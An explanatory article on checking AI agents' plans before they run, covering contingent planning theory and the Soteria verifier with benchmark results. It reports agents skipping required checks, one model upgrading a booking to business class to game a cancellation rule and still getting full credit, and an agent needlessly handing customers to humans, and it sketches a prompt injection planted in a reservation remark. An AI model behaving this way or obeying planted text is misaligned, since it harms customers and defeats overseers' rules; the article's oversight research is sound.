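# Reviewing an AI agent's plan before it runs, when later steps depend on what it will find

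## Plans, observations and side effects

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets the model use other software, read the results and continue for many steps until it finishes a task. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office administration. Some steps are hard to undo, such as making a payment, deleting a file or messaging a customer, so the people responsible for an agent often want to check its plan before it starts. They can only partly check the plan in advance, because the right later steps tend to depend on what the agent learns along the way.

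### What happens in a run

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, a set of tools and written instructions. During a run, a program sends the model the instructions, the user's request and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model returns text or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. This loop repeats until the model responds without a tool call, an error occurs or the run reaches its turn limit.

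One such request is a tool call. It names a piece of outside software and fills in its arguments, for example "look up reservation" with the reservation number RES123. Whatever comes back is an observation: a customer record, a number, a confirmation, an error message. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, a system for checking agents' plans against written rules, write a run down as a trace,

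(a₁, x₁, r₁), (a₂, x₂, r₂), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ),

where each a is a tool, x its arguments and r the result. Before the run starts, every r is blank. Many of the x are blank too, since the agent copies them out of earlier results, and even the choice of the second or third tool may hang on what the first one returned.

A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent. In the definition that He and colleagues use, a read-only tool leaves the outside world unchanged, while any other tool may change it. OpenAI similarly distinguishes data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which send emails or update records. It advises developers to rate each tool's risk by whether it has write access, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

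A reviewer cannot always tell from the outside whether a tool only reads or also writes. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's supplier attach labels. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains on its blog that the labels state whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a repeat call is safe, and whether it interacts with the open world beyond its own system. A tool without labels counts as the worst case on all four. But the labels are only hints, and nothing in the standard stops a dishonest supplier from marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files. A reviewer who uses the labels to sort a plan's calls into reads and writes is relying on whoever wrote them. A read can also do harm if the query leaks private information.

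### Cancelling a reservation

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of test environments in which an agent serves a simulated customer. One of them is an airline with 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The design is based on *τ-bench* (2024), where the agent can reach the databases only through tools and has to follow a written policy. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the airline agent's six write tools and six read tools by name. The write tools let the agent book, cancel, issue a compensation certificate, or change the flights, passengers or baggage on a reservation. The read tools let it search for flights and look up users, reservations, flight status and airports. Its only other tools are a calculator and a transfer to a human employee.

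Suppose a customer asks this agent to cancel reservation RES123 and refund it if the rules allow. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if any of these is true: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. When the request arrives, the agent does not know the booking time or whether the customer has flown. The airline's software does not check the rules before cancelling, so a mistaken cancellation would go through.

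He and colleagues give the agent extra tools for the flown check and for the age of the booking, and in one illustration they give the refund a tool of its own. (In the original environment the refund simply follows the cancellation and reaches the customer's payment method within five to seven business days.) With those additions the calls run in this order:

| Tool call | Kind | What it waits for |
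|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up reservation RES123 | reads | only the customer's request |
| 2. Check whether the customer has flown any of the flights | reads | the list of flights, from call 1 |
| 3. Work out the hours since booking | reads | the booking time, from call 1 |
| 4. Cancel the reservation | changes the booking | "nothing flown" from call 2, and 24 hours or less from call 3 or else another of the four grounds |
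| 5. Refund the customer | moves money | the amount, from call 1, and the confirmation of call 4 |

The policy also requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer before it changes the booking database, even for a permitted cancellation.

In the run that He and colleagues trace, call 2 confirms that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip, call 3 returns a booking age of 12 hours, and the agent cancels the booking in call 4. If call 3 had returned 26 hours, the booking's age would not have justified the cancellation, and the agent would have had to look for another ground in the cabin class, the insurance or the flight's status.

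Agents often skip the required reads when nothing enforces them. In a study by He and colleagues, four models attempted the 50 airline tasks with the policy in the prompt and nothing to block a bad tool call. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini completed 48% of the tasks, but only 34% without breaking one of the 24 rules the researchers had formalised. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which did best of the four, still broke rules 11 times. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it and a second reservation without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown. The benchmark's own scoring gave that run full credit because cancellation was the expected action. Some of these violations may be procedural, since an agent that worked out from the reservation record that nobody had flown, without calling the dedicated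 tool, would also count as breaking the rule. The upgrade is harder to excuse because it was a side effect, and the policy did not permit upgrading as a way around its cancellation conditions.

### Choosing step by step, or planning first

The airline agent could work through its five calls in two quite different ways. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, proposed that a model alternate between reasoning in words and acting, and the loop they described has become one of the most common designs for agents. At step t the model picks its action from the context

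cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

which holds every observation o and every action a so far. Among the actions are thoughts, pieces of text that change nothing outside the agent but join the context and inform later steps. The airline agent might write that it needs the booking details, make call 1, read the record, write that it must rule out flown flights, and make call 2. It may sketch a plan in one of its thoughts, but nothing binds it to the sketch.

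ReAct's advantage is that each step can take account of the last result. Yao and colleagues report success rates 34 percentage points higher on ALFWorld, a text game, and 10 points higher on WebShop, a simulated online shop, than those of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test problems. Depending on earlier results is also a weakness when those results are poor. Yao and colleagues attribute 23% of a sample of failed runs on a question-answering test to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering.

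The other way is to write the plan first, which Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) call plan-then-execute in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*. A planner, usually a capable model, writes out all the steps before any tool runs, and an executor then carries them out. The plan may be a numbered list, a structured data file or a graph that records which steps depend on which. Between the two stages, a person or a program can inspect the plan and send it back, which is the design's main appeal for advance review. The design also saves money, since the expensive model may run only once. However, it is rigid, because a flawed plan goes ahead unless the system can replan.

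A bare list of the five airline calls would be a bad plan because call 4 is right in some runs and wrong in others. The agent needs a branching plan, which states the condition under which it cancels and what it does otherwise. How much the plan leaves to the executor also matters. Del Rosario and colleagues note that the executor can be a simple script, a small model or a full ReAct agent. If the plan's only step is "deal with the cancellation" and a ReAct agent carries it out, the reviewer learns very little from the plan, because the agent makes all the important choices after the review.

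### Observations that an attacker has written

Observations are risky as well as unknown, because some contain text from people other than the user. Such text can carry a prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes as untrusted text or data that enters an AI system with malicious contents meant to override the system's instructions, often to get at private data. The attack works because, as Model Context Protocol notes, models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those that an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar entry. If the airline's reservations had a field for remarks, someone could type into it an order to skip the checks and refund $1,000. A ReAct agent would read that remark immediately before choosing its next call, so the remark could introduce a step that nobody foresaw, instead of only determining which of the foreseeable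 steps applies. Del Rosario and colleagues consider the chief security benefit of plan-then-execute to be that the planner fixes the sequence of calls before any outside text arrives. The text can still end up in the arguments of a planned call, such as the body of an email that the agent was going to send anyway.

### When a check can happen

Developers can test the agent before they deploy it. In the 50 airline tasks, for example, a simulated customer talks to the agent, and a program then compares the state of the database with the expected state. The testers know the model, the tools and the policy, and because they invent the reservations, they also know every observation. They do not know what real customers will ask or what the records behind those requests will contain. The test gives them a success rate over invented cases, which does not establish whether the agent should cancel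 RES123.

Someone checking a plan before a particular run has the actual request, the plan, the policy and any guarantees about results in the tools' documentation, but no observations. Nothing has happened yet, so rejecting the plan only loses time. The checker can also follow the plan to its end, and so can check rules about what must happen later. For example, one of the rules that He and colleagues wrote for office tasks requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. The checker can see whether every path that includes the write also includes the later read, while someone watching the run can't tell at the moment of writing whether the agent will comply.

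During the run, a monitor can check each call just before it goes out and block it. Unlike the earlier checkers, it has the call's exact arguments and the results so far, which here identify the reservation and show that it was booked 12 hours ago and that no part of it has been flown. It still lacks the later results, and it cannot undo calls that have already gone through. If the agent has cancelled the reservation and the monitor then blocks the refund because the amount is wrong, the customer is temporarily left without a seat or the money.

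Of these checks, only the one before the run deals with this customer's request while every side effect is still avoidable. The reviewer has no results to go on at that point, so they can judge only a rule for acting, not the actions themselves. The cancellation policy depends on five facts (flown, booked within 24 hours, cancelled by the airline, business class, insurance that covers the reason). If these are treated as independent yes-or-no questions, they combine in 32 ways. In 16 of them, the customer has flown at least part of the trip and the agent must transfer the case. In 15, the agent may cancel. In the remaining one, no ground for cancellation applies and the agent must refuse. Before call 1, the reviewer does not know which of the 32 applies, so they cannot approve the cancellation of RES123 outright.

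Reviewers can check whether the plan leads to the right act in each of the 32 cases, provided that the plan states its conditions and the tools return what their documentation promises. Suppose a plan cancels if the customer has flown nothing and booked within 24 hours, and otherwise declines. Without running anything, a reviewer can work out that this plan never cancels against the policy but turns away 7 of the 15 customers who were entitled to cancel. If the plan is only "cancel if appropriate", the reviewer can't work out the outcomes in advance. The model will decide all 32 cases during the run, so approving such a plan amounts to trusting the model.

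## Plans that branch on what is found

Long before language models, researchers in automated planning, the part of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, wrote programs that had to act on incomplete information. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) lists Warren's Warplan-C (1976) and Peot and Smith's CNLP (1992) among the programs that produce branching plans. The field distinguishes four kinds of plan, which differ in how much is decided before the run.

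### Four kinds of plan

A linear plan is a fixed sequence of actions. For the airline agent, it might be to look up RES123, cancel it, and refund the customer. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) explains that such a sequence is enough when there is only one possible starting situation and every action has exactly one outcome, because the planner can then compute every later situation in advance. But the airline agent has 32 possible starting situations. The linear plan gives the right result in the 15 where the policy allows a cancellation and the wrong result in the other 17.

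A conformant plan is also a fixed sequence, but it reaches the goal whatever the facts are, without the agent checking them. *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (Haslum and Jonsson, 1999) defines it using sets of situations. Let B₀ be the set of situations that might hold at the start, and let Bᵢ be the set of situations that action i could produce from any member of Bᵢ₋₁. A plan of n actions is conformant if every situation in Bₙ satisfies the goal. Smith and Weld give the example of an instrument that may or may not be sterile. Finding out is hard and sterilising it is easy, so the sensible plan is to sterilise it regardless.

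For the airline, a conformant way to avoid wrongful cancellations is to transfer every request to a human employee. The agent then never breaks the cancellation rules, but the employee also has to handle the 16 cases the agent could have settled itself. Cancelling in every case would not work, because an action taken just in case has its side effects in every case. Smith and Weld illustrate this with a puzzle about two packages, one of which contains a bomb that can be disarmed by dunking the package in a toilet. Dunking both packages is a conformant plan, unless the first dunking clogs the toilet. The second dunking is then impossible, and no conformant plan exists.

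A contingent plan, or branching plan, has the agent use sensing actions to gather information, then choose what to do based on what it finds. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII, a planner for a software agent that typed commands into a UNIX computer. The paper follows *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) in separating an action's causal effects, which are its side effects, from its observational effects, which change only the agent's model of the world.

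Rintanen defines a branching plan as a graph with two kinds of node. An operator node names an action and the node that comes after it. A branch node holds a list of guards, each with its own next node. The guards may refer only to facts that the agent can observe, and exactly one of them must be true whenever the agent arrives at the node. For the cancellation, a plan of this kind could read:

1. Look up RES123 and check whether the customer has flown any part of it.
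2. If so, transfer the case to a human and stop.
3. If not, check the four grounds for cancelling.
4. If none of them holds, decline and stop.
5. If at least one holds, list the details and ask the customer to confirm.
6. If the customer says yes, cancel and refund. If the customer says no, stop.

This plan leads to the right act in all 32 cases, as long as the tools return accurate results.

The most complete kind of branching plan is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, including those the agent doesn't expect to reach. Planning researchers call it a universal plan. For the airline, it would cover the case where someone else cancels RES123 while the agent is waiting for the customer's answer, and the case where the refund has gone out but the booking still stands. The six-step plan covers neither. *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000)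 defines three grades of completeness for universal plans and shows that a plan of modest size that is also quick to consult cannot achieve even the weakest grade in general, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists believe it doesn't. A reviewer therefore shouldn't expect a short table that gives the right action in every situation.

### Counting the paths

If a run contains k observations and each has b outcomes that the agent can tell apart, a branching plan can have up to bᵏ paths, because each observation can multiply the number of paths by b. Ten observations allow up to 1,024 paths with two outcomes each, and almost 9.8 million with five. Golden and colleagues thought that listing every branch in advance was appropriate in critical settings with irreversible actions, but they called the exponential growth in planning time "daunting" and built XII to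 alternate between planning and acting instead.

The formula gives only an upper limit, and how close real agents' plans come to it has to be measured. In the cancellation plan, the five facts and the customer's answer combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but the plan has only four paths, because the agent's part ends at once if a flight has already been flown, and all four grounds for cancelling lead to the same next step. Branches can also rejoin. Suppose a plan makes ten yes-or-no checks in a row, takes one of two actions after each, and then continues to the same next check. It has 1,024 paths, but a reviewer can read it as ten checks and twenty actions.

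A well-chosen guard saves even more, because it reduces b. If the software reports a booking's age in minutes, bookings made within the past year can have more than 525,000 different ages. The guard "booked within 24 hours" sorts them into two classes. Two classes are enough because the policy treats every age within a class the same way. The refund amount needs no branch, since the plan can have the agent copy it from the reservation record into the refund call. The reviewer then approves the copying without knowing the amount, and can add a guard that sends unusually large refunds to a human.

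The agent may still be unable to choose a branch if it learns a number only roughly. Petrick, in *An Extension of Knowledge-Level Planning to Interval-Valued Functions*, studies conditional plans in which the planner uses intervals to reason about numerical quantities. Suppose the reservation record gives only the date of booking. At noon, a booking dated yesterday is between 12 and 36 hours old, so the agent can't tell whether it was made more than 24 hours ago. The plan then needs a third branch, or another tool call that returns the exact time.

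An agent that finds no flown flights in a list can conclude that the customer has not flown only if the list is complete. To handle this, the XII agent recorded, after listing a directory, that the directory contained no other files. The record also kept it from looking again. Golden and colleagues report that, on a set of 22 file-handling problems, the agent executed 55 steps with this kind of knowledge and 724 without it. It also failed to finish eight of the problems within the time limit when it lacked this knowledge.

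Some guards have a yes-or-no answer but still require interpretation. To decide whether the insurance "covers the reason for cancelling", for example, somebody has to interpret what the customer wrote. If a language model does this during the run, the reviewer can check what the agent will do after a yes or a no, but can't work out which messages will count as a yes.

### Plans that might fail and plans that retry

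So far each tool has returned one of the expected results. Real software also times out, and an action may have several outcomes even when the agent knows the starting situation exactly. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three levels of guarantee for such cases. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal, while a strong plan always reaches it. A strong cyclic plan may require the agent to repeat steps, but the run can still end from every point it reaches, and it ends only when the goal is met. Cimatti and colleagues give a planning algorithm for each level and prove that all three are correct and complete.

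The airline's linear plan is weak because it gives the right result only if the facts support cancellation. The six-step plan is strong if every tool call succeeds. Adding "if the lookup times out, try again" makes it strong cyclic. Rintanen's example of such a plan is to throw a die until it shows a six. The chance of no six in n throws is (5/6)ⁿ, which is about 16% after ten throws and 1% after 25. A six therefore comes up eventually with probability 1, though no fixed number of throws guarantees it.

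This guarantee holds only if each attempt has a real chance of success. If the reservation system is down for the night, the agent can retry for hours. A reviewer can ask for a limit, such as five attempts followed by a transfer to a human. That makes the plan strong again if a transfer counts as an acceptable ending. Retrying a lookup is usually harmless, but retrying a refund that seemed to fail could pay the customer twice.

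### Finding a plan and checking one

Computing a branching plan can be extremely hard. The main theorems concern plan existence, the question of whether any plan is certain to reach the goal. They assume a finite list of yes-or-no facts that describe the world and a fixed list of actions with known possible outcomes, and they set no limit on the plan's length. Rintanen summarises the results for problems with several possible starting situations:

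| What the agent can observe | Every action has one outcome | Actions may have several outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | PSPACE | EXP |
| Nothing (conformant planning) | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Some facts (contingent planning) | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

These classes describe how the memory or time needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. PSPACE problems need polynomial memory, and EXPSPACE problems may need exponential memory. EXP problems may need exponential time, and for 2-EXP problems the exponent itself can grow exponentially. The problem in each entry belongs to the class shown and is as hard as any other problem in that class. Haslum and Jonsson proved the conformant result for actions with several outcomes, and Rintanen proved the 2-EXP result. If there is only one starting situation and every action has one outcome, all three rows of the first column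 become PSPACE.

The jump occurs because an agent that cannot see all the facts must reason about the set of situations that might hold. With n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ situations and 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of situations. The airline's five facts give 32 situations but about 4.3 billion sets. Haslum and Jonsson use the same count to show that if a conformant plan exists, then one exists with at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, because a plan never needs to pass through the same set twice.

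Requiring a plan to be certain to succeed makes the problem simpler in one respect, because exact probabilities then don't matter. If the plan must instead succeed with a probability of at least, say, 95%, and the agent can observe nothing, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a plan exists. Rintanen credits this result to Madani, Hanks and Condon.

A reviewer has an easier job than the planner because the plan already exists. Haslum and Jonsson also consider conformant plans whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Deciding whether such a plan exists takes only polynomial memory, because an algorithm can write down a candidate and then explore its possible executions one at a time. A reviewer can use the second step alone to check a given plan. This may take exponential time when there are many executions, but a single bad one is enough to reject the plan.

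For branching plans, Rintanen defines an execution graph, in which each point combines a situation with a place in the plan. The plan solves the problem if success is still possible from every point an execution can reach. In the airline example, the five facts and the customer's answer give 64 combinations, and each leads the agent through about ten steps at most, so a program can check them all in roughly 640 steps. Finding a plan can involve many more possibilities, since there are 3³², or about 1.9 quadrillion, ways to assign one of three acts (cancel, decline or transfer) to the 32 cases. A planner doesn't have to try them all here, because it can settle each case separately. Harder problems can't be divided so easily, since the same action has to work in every situation that the agent can't tell apart.

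*Tractable Plan Existence Does Not Imply Tractable Plan Generation* describes a class of problems in which deciding whether a plan exists takes polynomial time but writing the plan out is provably intractable. It also points out a danger in releasing a plan in instalments, since someone may carry out a long first part before learning that the problem has no solution. An agent that needs a guarantee of success still faces the difficulty if it chooses one step at a time, because its next action is safe only if some successful plan remains from every situation the action could lead to.

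### The argument that advance review is impossible

All these results assume that someone has listed the possible observations. A sceptic could argue that for an agent at work in the real world, advance review is hopeless:

1. The right later steps depend on observations.
2. Nobody can know the observations before the run.
3. Therefore nobody can review the later steps before the run.

A reviewer can check the six-step plan against all 32 cases without knowing which one applies. So although both of the sceptic's premises are true of RES123, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it also depends on the false assumption that reviewing a step requires knowing that it will happen. The conclusion fails whenever the possible observations fall into a few foreseen classes, the agent can tell which class it is facing, and the same remaining steps are right for every case in a class.

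Foreseeing all the classes is hard. The slides *On the Semantics of Deliberation in IndiGolog* include an example from Levesque about a traveller who doesn't know the departure gate. The plan is to go to the airport, check the departures, go to gate A if the flight is there, and otherwise go to gate B. This plan is correct if the flight must leave from one of the two gates. But if the board shows the flight is cancelled, the traveller still goes to gate B, because "otherwise" covers outcomes the planner never considered. Reviewers should therefore compare a plan's guards with everything the tool can return, including errors and empty results.

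An unknown number of items is much less of a problem for a reviewer. When asked to print all the files in a directory, the agent XII would list the files before planning how to print each one. A reviewer could still have approved the instruction "print every file in the listing" beforehand, because the action is the same however many files there are.

The sceptic's conclusion does hold when an observation can require a kind of action that nobody listed. Suppose the record for RES123 contains a note that the customer has died and the executor wants the refund sent to a different account. The agent might need to check a legal document and contact the executor, but none of the plan's branches includes those steps. The same problem arises when a user asks an agent to do whatever a letter requests, because the steps are in the letter rather than in the plan. In such cases the reviewer can't examine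 the action or its guard. The complexity theorems don't help, because they assume a complete list of facts and actions from the start.

An observation may come too late to help, even if the planner foresaw every possible result. Golden and colleagues discuss Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors and can't find out what is behind a door without opening it. A reviewer can examine both outcomes and see the danger, but no branch placed after the opening can save the man from the tiger. Making the plan safe would require a way to look behind the doors first.

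Plans usually handle unforeseen observations with a final branch that sends everything else to a human. The reviewer can then approve a plan that covers every possible observation, although the agent will leave some tasks unfinished. This works only if the agent recognises an unlisted case. If it treats the executor's note as an ordinary cancellation, it will follow an approved branch to the wrong result. The review is more useful when fewer requests end in the last branch. If 3 in 100 do, the reviewer has examined nearly all of the agent's work in advance, but if 60 in 100 do, a person still has to make most of the decisions during the run.

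## Proving a branching plan against written rules

A reviewer can check the six-step cancellation plan case by case because the airline's rule depends on only five facts. But a whole policy may contain dozens of rules, and many concern the order of calls or the source of a number rather than a yes-or-no fact. Static verification uses a proof instead of a list of cases: a program checks, without running the plan, whether the plan obeys the rules for every result the tools could return. He and colleagues at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake built Soteria to do this for plans that a language model writes in response to a request.

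### Rules and tool contracts

The verifier needs the policy in a form that a machine can check. Each rule becomes a specification, which is a formula about permitted sequences of tool calls. The airline's rule about flown flights becomes

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true.

Every call c that cancels a reservation needs an earlier call c′ (c′ ≺ c) to the tool that checks for flown flights. That check must concern the same reservation number (rid) and return true, meaning that the customer has flown none of the reservation's flights.

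Some rules concern where a value comes from. For example, a refund amount must depend on the result of an earlier reservation lookup, which is written in the formula as c′.r ⇝ c.amount. The verifier can confirm that a plan copies the amount from the record before anyone knows the amount.

Because the verifier has no tool results, it also needs a contract that describes how each tool behaves. A tool contract consists of a precondition P, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition Q, which the verifier assumes holds afterwards. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. If the contract for the tool that computes a booking's age guarantees only that the result is a number, the verifier has to check the plan for every number.

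In Soteria, a language model drafts the contracts and specifications from the policy document and the tools' documentation. The researchers then correct the drafts by hand, checking the policy clause by clause for rules the model missed. This took a few hours for each of three domains and produced 24 specifications for the airline, 33 for a retailer and 41 for office and computing tasks. The same specifications apply to every request in the domain.

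### Catching a missing check

Soteria represents a plan as a graph of states. A transition between states can make one tool call and store the result in a variable, and it may have a guard that tests the variables. A plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the agent can't safely continue.

He and colleagues give the following plan for cancelling RES123. For brevity, the plan uses only one of the four grounds for cancellation, a booking made within the last 24 hours.

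| State | What the agent does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | looks up the reservation and stores it as resv | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | computes the hours since booking and stores them as hrs | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | makes no call | DO_CANCEL if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | cancels the reservation | DONE |
| DONE | ends with the task complete | none |
| NOT_PERMITTED | ends without cancelling | none |

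The plan looks reasonable, but it never checks whether the customer has already flown. To find the mistake, the verifier works through the graph and computes a symbolic state Σ(s) for each state s. This is a formula that covers every combination of values the variables could have when the agent arrives there. Along each transition, the verifier adds the guard and the postcondition of any tool call to the formula. Where several transitions lead to the same state, it joins their formulas with "or". For this plan it gets:

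- Σ(LOOKUP): the reservation number is valid
- Σ(CHECK_AGE) = Σ(LOOKUP) ∧ Q(lookup)
- Σ(CHECK_RULES) = Σ(CHECK_AGE) ∧ Q(hours)
- Σ(DO_CANCEL) = Σ(CHECK_RULES) ∧ hrs ≤ 24
- Σ(NOT_PERMITTED) = Σ(CHECK_RULES) ∧ hrs > 24

The variable hrs stands for any number the contract allows, so the last two formulas cover bookings of every possible age. Soteria then passes three kinds of check to Dafny, an automated program verifier.

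The contract check tests whether every tool call meets its precondition. For the cancellation, Dafny must prove that the formula Σ(DO_CANCEL) implies the precondition P(cancel). If the cancellation tool requires only a valid reservation number, the proof succeeds, because that fact has been in the formula since LOOKUP.

The progress check looks for states the agent can never reach and states where it could get stuck. At CHECK_RULES, every number satisfies either hrs ≤ 24 or hrs > 24, so the agent can always continue. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would match neither guard, and Dafny would report the gap. But a branch labelled "otherwise" always passes this check, so the check would miss the flaw in the traveller's plan for finding the departure gate.

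The third check is for compliance with the policy. For the purposes of the proof, the verifier numbers the calls along each path, keeps a log of every call that a rule mentions, and records which tool results contributed to each variable. It then turns each rule into a statement that must hold at every state where the plan can end. If C is the log of cancellations and N the log of flown checks, the rule about flown flights becomes

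for every i with 0 ≤ i < |C|, there is a j with 0 ≤ j < |N| such that N[j].step < C[i].step, N[j].rid = C[i].rid and N[j].result = true.

At NOT_PERMITTED, C is empty, so the statement is true. At DONE, C has one entry and N has none. No j satisfies 0 ≤ j < 0, so the statement is false, and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool, with a message naming the broken rule. The rejection doesn't depend on whether the holder of RES123 has flown, since the plan would cancel either way.

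The planner receives the message and tries again, with up to eight retries in the main experiments. Adding the flown check between the lookup and the age calculation isn't enough by itself. The tool can return false, and a plan that ignored the answer would still fail the proof. The following version uses it:

1. LOOKUP looks up the reservation and leads to CHECK_FLOWN.
2. CHECK_FLOWN calls the tool that checks for flown flights, stores the answer as ok, and leads to CHECK_AGE.
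3. CHECK_AGE computes hrs and leads to CHECK_RULES.
4. CHECK_RULES leads to TRANSFER if ok is false, to DO_CANCEL if ok is true and hrs ≤ 24, and otherwise to NOT_PERMITTED.
5. DO_CANCEL cancels the reservation and ends the plan. TRANSFER sends the case to a human employee and ends the plan.

The only path to a cancellation now makes four calls, which the verifier numbers from 0 to 3. The flown check is call 1 and the cancellation is call 3. Both use the same reservation number, and the guard ensures that ok is true. The statement therefore holds on this path, and it holds on the other two because they contain no cancellation.

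The repaired plan still turns away customers who qualify only on one of the other three grounds. None of the three checks catches this, because the two cancellation rules never require the agent to cancel. They only limit when it may, so an agent that refused everyone would satisfy both.

### Larger plans

Language models have trouble writing long plans correctly. To shorten the plans, He and colleagues turn each standard procedure, such as a cancellation or a refund, into a sub-plan with its own contract. Soteria verifies each sub-plan once. A larger plan can then use it like a tool, and the verifier relies on the contract instead of rechecking the sub-plan's steps.

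He and colleagues tested the effect of sub-plans on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. Soteria fully verified the plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans, against 38 of 60 without them. It verified 48.5% of plans on the first attempt with sub-plans and 23.3% without. The remaining failures were also easier to fix with sub-plans, because most were syntax errors. Without sub-plans, plans kept breaking the rules even after several retries.

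Soteria rejects any plan that contains a loop, because its method has to process the states in a fixed order. A planner therefore can't write "if the lookup times out, go back and try again". If a tool fails during the run, the program reports the error to the model, which can retry the call without leaving its place in the plan. For a list of unknown length, the planner can use an instruction that applies the same procedure to every item.

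A plan may also leave a judgment to a language model. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the model picks suitable flights, and the plan requires at least one flight in the result and enough seats on each. Dafny assumes this condition during the proof, and Soteria tests it during the run. A seat count is easy to test, but when the model has to interpret a customer's reason for cancelling, no simple condition on the output separates a right answer from a wrong one. *Lean4Agent* (2026), which checks agent workflows in the proof language Lean, explicitly makes a similar assumption, that a model step can produce a result satisfying its postconditions if its preconditions hold when it starts.

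*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies a more general limit. Static methods need a finite plan specified in advance, while most agents in use decide their steps as they go. *Agentproof* (2026) checks workflows that meet this condition because developers draw the graph when they build the agent. It can check whether a path leads to a destructive tool without human review. Dantas and colleagues report that 55% of the 18 workflows it tested failed a rule requiring such a review. Soteria instead has the agent write a new finite plan at each turn, so it can handle requests that the developers didn't foresee. However, the proof covers only the current plan, and the customer's next message may require a new plan.

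### What the experiments found

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for the airline, 114 for the retailer and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing tasks. They ran each task with four models and compared Soteria with four alternatives. One was the model with the policy in its prompt and no other protection. The other three were NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to judge every proposed call, and AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which check the run against formal rules as it proceeds.

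Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of the formal rules. Soteria reached 100% with every model on every benchmark, and none of the alternatives exceeded 93%. The success rate is the share of tasks the agent completes without breaking any of those rules. The table gives Soteria's success rate in per cent, then the best alternative's.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
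|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0 / 50.0 | 35.1 / 20.2 | 11.6 / 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 38.6 | 16.3 / 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 / 30.0 | 56.1 / 31.6 | 9.3 / 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0 / 56.0 | 90.4 / 46.5 | 18.6 / 11.6 |

The perfect conformance score is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on the same rules that Soteria enforces during the run. Its monitor checks each proposed call against them and blocks any call that would break one. He and colleagues also corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results. The score shows that the enforcement works, but the agent could still have done something the airline would object to.

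To separate the effects of the parts, the researchers added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance / success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance / success |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% / 44% | 54% / 32% |
| Plus verification | 80% / 46% | 56% / 32% |
| Plus sub-plans | 80% / 50% | 58% / 38% |
| Plus run-time monitor | 100% / 60% | 100% / 62% |

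Verifying the plan did little to stop violations when the agent could depart from it. The largest improvement came when the monitor was added. But no configuration combined the monitor with an unverified plan, so we can't determine from this experiment how much the advance proof contributes once a monitor is in place. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, which enforces rules during the run without a verified plan. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Soteria had only three planning retries in those runs, which may explain part of the drop from 60%.

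The retail tasks give the clearest evidence that plans help. Without protection, Claude Opus 4.6 made the expected change in 57% of the tasks that required one. It often collected the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. With Soteria, it made the change every time, because the plan specified which call to make and when. This benefit comes from having a clear plan, so an unverified plan might provide some of it too.

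On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 tasks (30.2%) without protection and 8 (18.6%) with Soteria. Only 5 of the 13 unprotected completions broke no rule. Most violations on this benchmark were skipped checks, such as not looking at the folder before writing a file or not reading the file back afterwards. Someone who considers those omissions harmless might reasonably prefer the unprotected agent.

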